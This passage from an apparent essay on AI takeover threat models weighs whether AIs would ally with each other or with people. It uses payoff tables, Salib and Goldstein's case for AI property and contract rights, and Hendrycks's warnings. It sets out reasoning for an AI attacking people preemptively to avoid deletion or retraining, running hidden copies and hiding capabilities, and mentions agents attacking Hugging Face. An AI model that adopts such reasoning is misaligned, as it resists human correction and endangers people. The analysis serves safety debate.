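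But weaker peoples did sometimes benefit from divisions among stronger ones. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France both found it useful as a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up territory to each. The Iroquois nations bargained with Britain and France for decades but lost much of their leverage after France gave up Canada in 1763. Coalitions also sometimes crossed the line between Europeans and everyone else, as when the Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés. The comparison with other species is weaker, because a tiger couldn't offer one band of hunters anything for turning on another. People can bargain, and they would start out owning the machines that AIs run on.

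The best argument on Hanson's side is that AIs would have trouble trusting each other enough to conspire. AIs working for different companies would answer to those companies, which would have strong reasons to check on them. An AI invited to conspire by a competitor's AI couldn't easily inspect the other AI's weights, and the invitation might be a trap.

This assumes that companies can keep their own AIs under control, but OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Those agents worked for one company and mostly ran on one model, so they are weak evidence of what rivals' AIs would do. Different companies' AIs might still turn out alike, because developers train them in similar ways. The price-fixing and peer-preservation experiments give little evidence that AIs favor each other simply because they are AIs, but nobody has tested this with AIs that stood to gain real power.

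A calculation with invented numbers shows how finely balanced the choice could be. Suppose one AI has a strength of 45, another has 40, and people have 15 altogether. Two of the three will combine against the third and divide the prize by strength. By the contest formula, with allies who neither help nor hinder one another (an s of 1), the stronger AI can expect:

| Its ally | Chance of winning | Its share if it wins | Average gain |
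|---|---|---|---|
| The other AI | 85% | 53% | 45% |
| People | 60% | 75% | 45% |

The two alliances are equally good, so the AI's choice would depend on factors the table leaves out. If defeat would do it serious harm, it should join the other AI and fight people, who are easier to beat. It should do the same if AIs work together better than they work with people, as Yudkowsky expects. But if the two AIs won, it would then face a rival almost as strong as itself. If it sided with people and won, it would face only people, whom it could beat three times out of four. People might therefore find an AI ally quite easily and have good reason to fear it afterwards.

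### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to make cooperating with people the better choice for an AI. They focus mainly on AIs that people can't reliably control but that can't be sure of defeating humanity. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can delete or retrain it if its goals are inconvenient. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, which gives people who expect an attack a reason to shut it down sooner.

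They illustrate this with a payoff table. In each cell, people's payoff comes first and the AIs' second.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

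Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because the AIs already expect people to shut them down. People could promise not to, but the AIs would have little reason to believe them. A contract not to fight would also be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, and there might be no court to hear it.

Their solution is to let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property, and sue anyone who damages them or their property. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have such rights. An AI might develop a vaccine, for instance, in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each trade brings both sides 3, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a surprise attack. The table then becomes:

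| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so fear alone could start a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and think granting the rights would help convince AIs that people intend to keep the peace.

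They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have had less conflict between the two groups in modern times. However, Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and the people in all these examples couldn't copy themselves or expect to become a thousand times more capable than their trading partners.

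### When trade is not enough

The result depends on how long both sides expect to keep trading. In the model, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today, and Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose each trade carries a 0.1% chance that trade then ends for good. Each side can expect to earn a total of 3,000 (3/0.001), however willing it is to continue, so a surprise attack worth 5,000 is the better choice. With these payoffs, trade is the better choice only if the chance of it ending stays below 0.06%.

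More valuable trades would make peace easier to keep. If each trade brought 30 instead of 3, peace could hold with a chance of trade ending as high as 0.6%. But a fast-growing capability gap would make peace harder to keep, because people might want to attack before the AIs became too strong. A known end date would also be dangerous, since each side would have a reason to attack shortly before it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome requires trade with no fixed end.

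They would deny AIs several other rights for similar reasons. An AI with a right to copy itself could soon outnumber people, one with a right to improve itself could quickly upset the balance of power, and one with full privacy could hide its capabilities. These restrictions might be hard to enforce against an AI with its own money, which could pay a company to run extra copies and keep them secret.

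Property could also help an AI dominate people by letting it pay for allies and guards, as wealth did for human upstarts. Applying the forager model would therefore mean trying to keep AIs poor. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit how much people can influence which AIs survive. Salib and Goldstein could answer that an AI with nothing to lose is more likely to fight. Both concerns are reasonable. Small bargains that people could cancel would be a safer way to test the idea than full legal rights, although an AI would have less reason to rely on such bargains.

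The model also treats humanity as one player and all AIs as another. Real people are divided, and Salib and Goldstein point out that a company shutting down an AI keeps the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. They argue that AIs can be treated as one player because identical copies with the same goals might act as a single agent. If so, people would have no rival AIs to recruit.

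If there were several independent AIs, one of them might, by the same reasoning, have a motive to defend people against another. An AI that earned its computing time from human customers would lose that time if a rival destroyed or enslaved them. But the rival could offer it at least as much computing time to stand aside.

### What people could still sell

This depends on people having something that AIs want. People could sell resources such as land or computer chips, but they could sell each only once. After that they would have to sell their labor.

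Salib and Goldstein argue that human labor could remain valuable even if AIs became better at every task. They illustrate this with an example of what economists call comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she would lose $500 of legal income by doing her taxes herself, so she hires Betty. An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time as Alice is, but it may be short of chips. It might then pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable.

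Whether this works depends on which resource the AI is short of. People need energy to live, but they don't need chips. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy were the AI's scarcest resource, it would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

Even an AI that was short of chips might not pay people enough to live on. Suppose a repair takes a person ten hours but takes an AI-controlled robot one hour of chip time, which the AI could otherwise use to earn $1,000. Ignoring the cost of the robot, the AI would pay a person up to $1,000 for the repair, or $100 an hour. If better software then let the robot do the repair in a hundredth of the chip time, the AI would pay at most $10, or $1 an hour. Wages would stay the same only if chip time also became a hundred times more valuable. Comparative advantage means people can find some trade that benefits both sides, but it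 doesn't guarantee a living wage, and a very powerful AI might gain more by taking people's land than by hiring them.

People could instead try to reduce what an AI would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein briefly suggest a "dead hand" system, modeled on a Soviet one for launching nuclear weapons, that would destroy resources AIs value if AIs took over. This would let people keep some bargaining power even if their labor was worth little. But the system could go off by accident, and an AI might disable it before attacking.

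### Who would be in charge

People would lead an alliance of humans and AIs if they set its aims and could dismiss any member, which they can do now because they own the hardware. But an ally as capable as the target would be roughly as hard to control, and a much weaker ally might not be able to help. People could partly avoid this problem by recruiting several weaker AIs from different developers, or AIs that are very good at one task, such as recognizing a particular agent's copies, but not at much else.

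If people couldn't lead, they might still be able to decide which of two stronger AIs prevails. In the earlier example, with AIs of strength 45 and 40, people's 15 makes whichever AI they join the stronger side. This would give them influence well beyond their own strength, much as a small party can decide which of two large ones governs. Suppose both AIs then become four times as strong, at 180 and 160, while people stay at 15. The ratio between the AIs is the same, but the weaker one and people together now have only 175, which is less than 180. People can no longer change which side is stronger, even though neither AI has done anything to exclude them. They would also lose their influence if the two AIs merged or made a lasting peace.

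People who could neither lead nor tip the balance would depend on their allies' protection. Hendrycks describes the relationship between people and an AI Leviathan as "symbiotic, or perhaps parasitical," because people would have so little to offer advanced AIs. He compares it to coral, which gives algae shelter and chemicals they need and receives as much as 90% of the organic material they produce. People might have to make AIs depend on them artificially, for example by designing AIs that could function properly only if people were doing well. He expects competition to favor AIs that escape this requirement, so he regards such designs as a way to gain time.

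People who depended on AIs for protection could live very comfortably, and many people might prefer that to a war they would probably lose. But the protectors would then have the power that the defeated AI had wanted, much as Alofu took Pimu's place. By the definition of leveling used for foragers, people would have succeeded only if they could still remove their protectors and refuse their orders. People would need to secure that ability before the fight, while the protecting AIs still needed their help.
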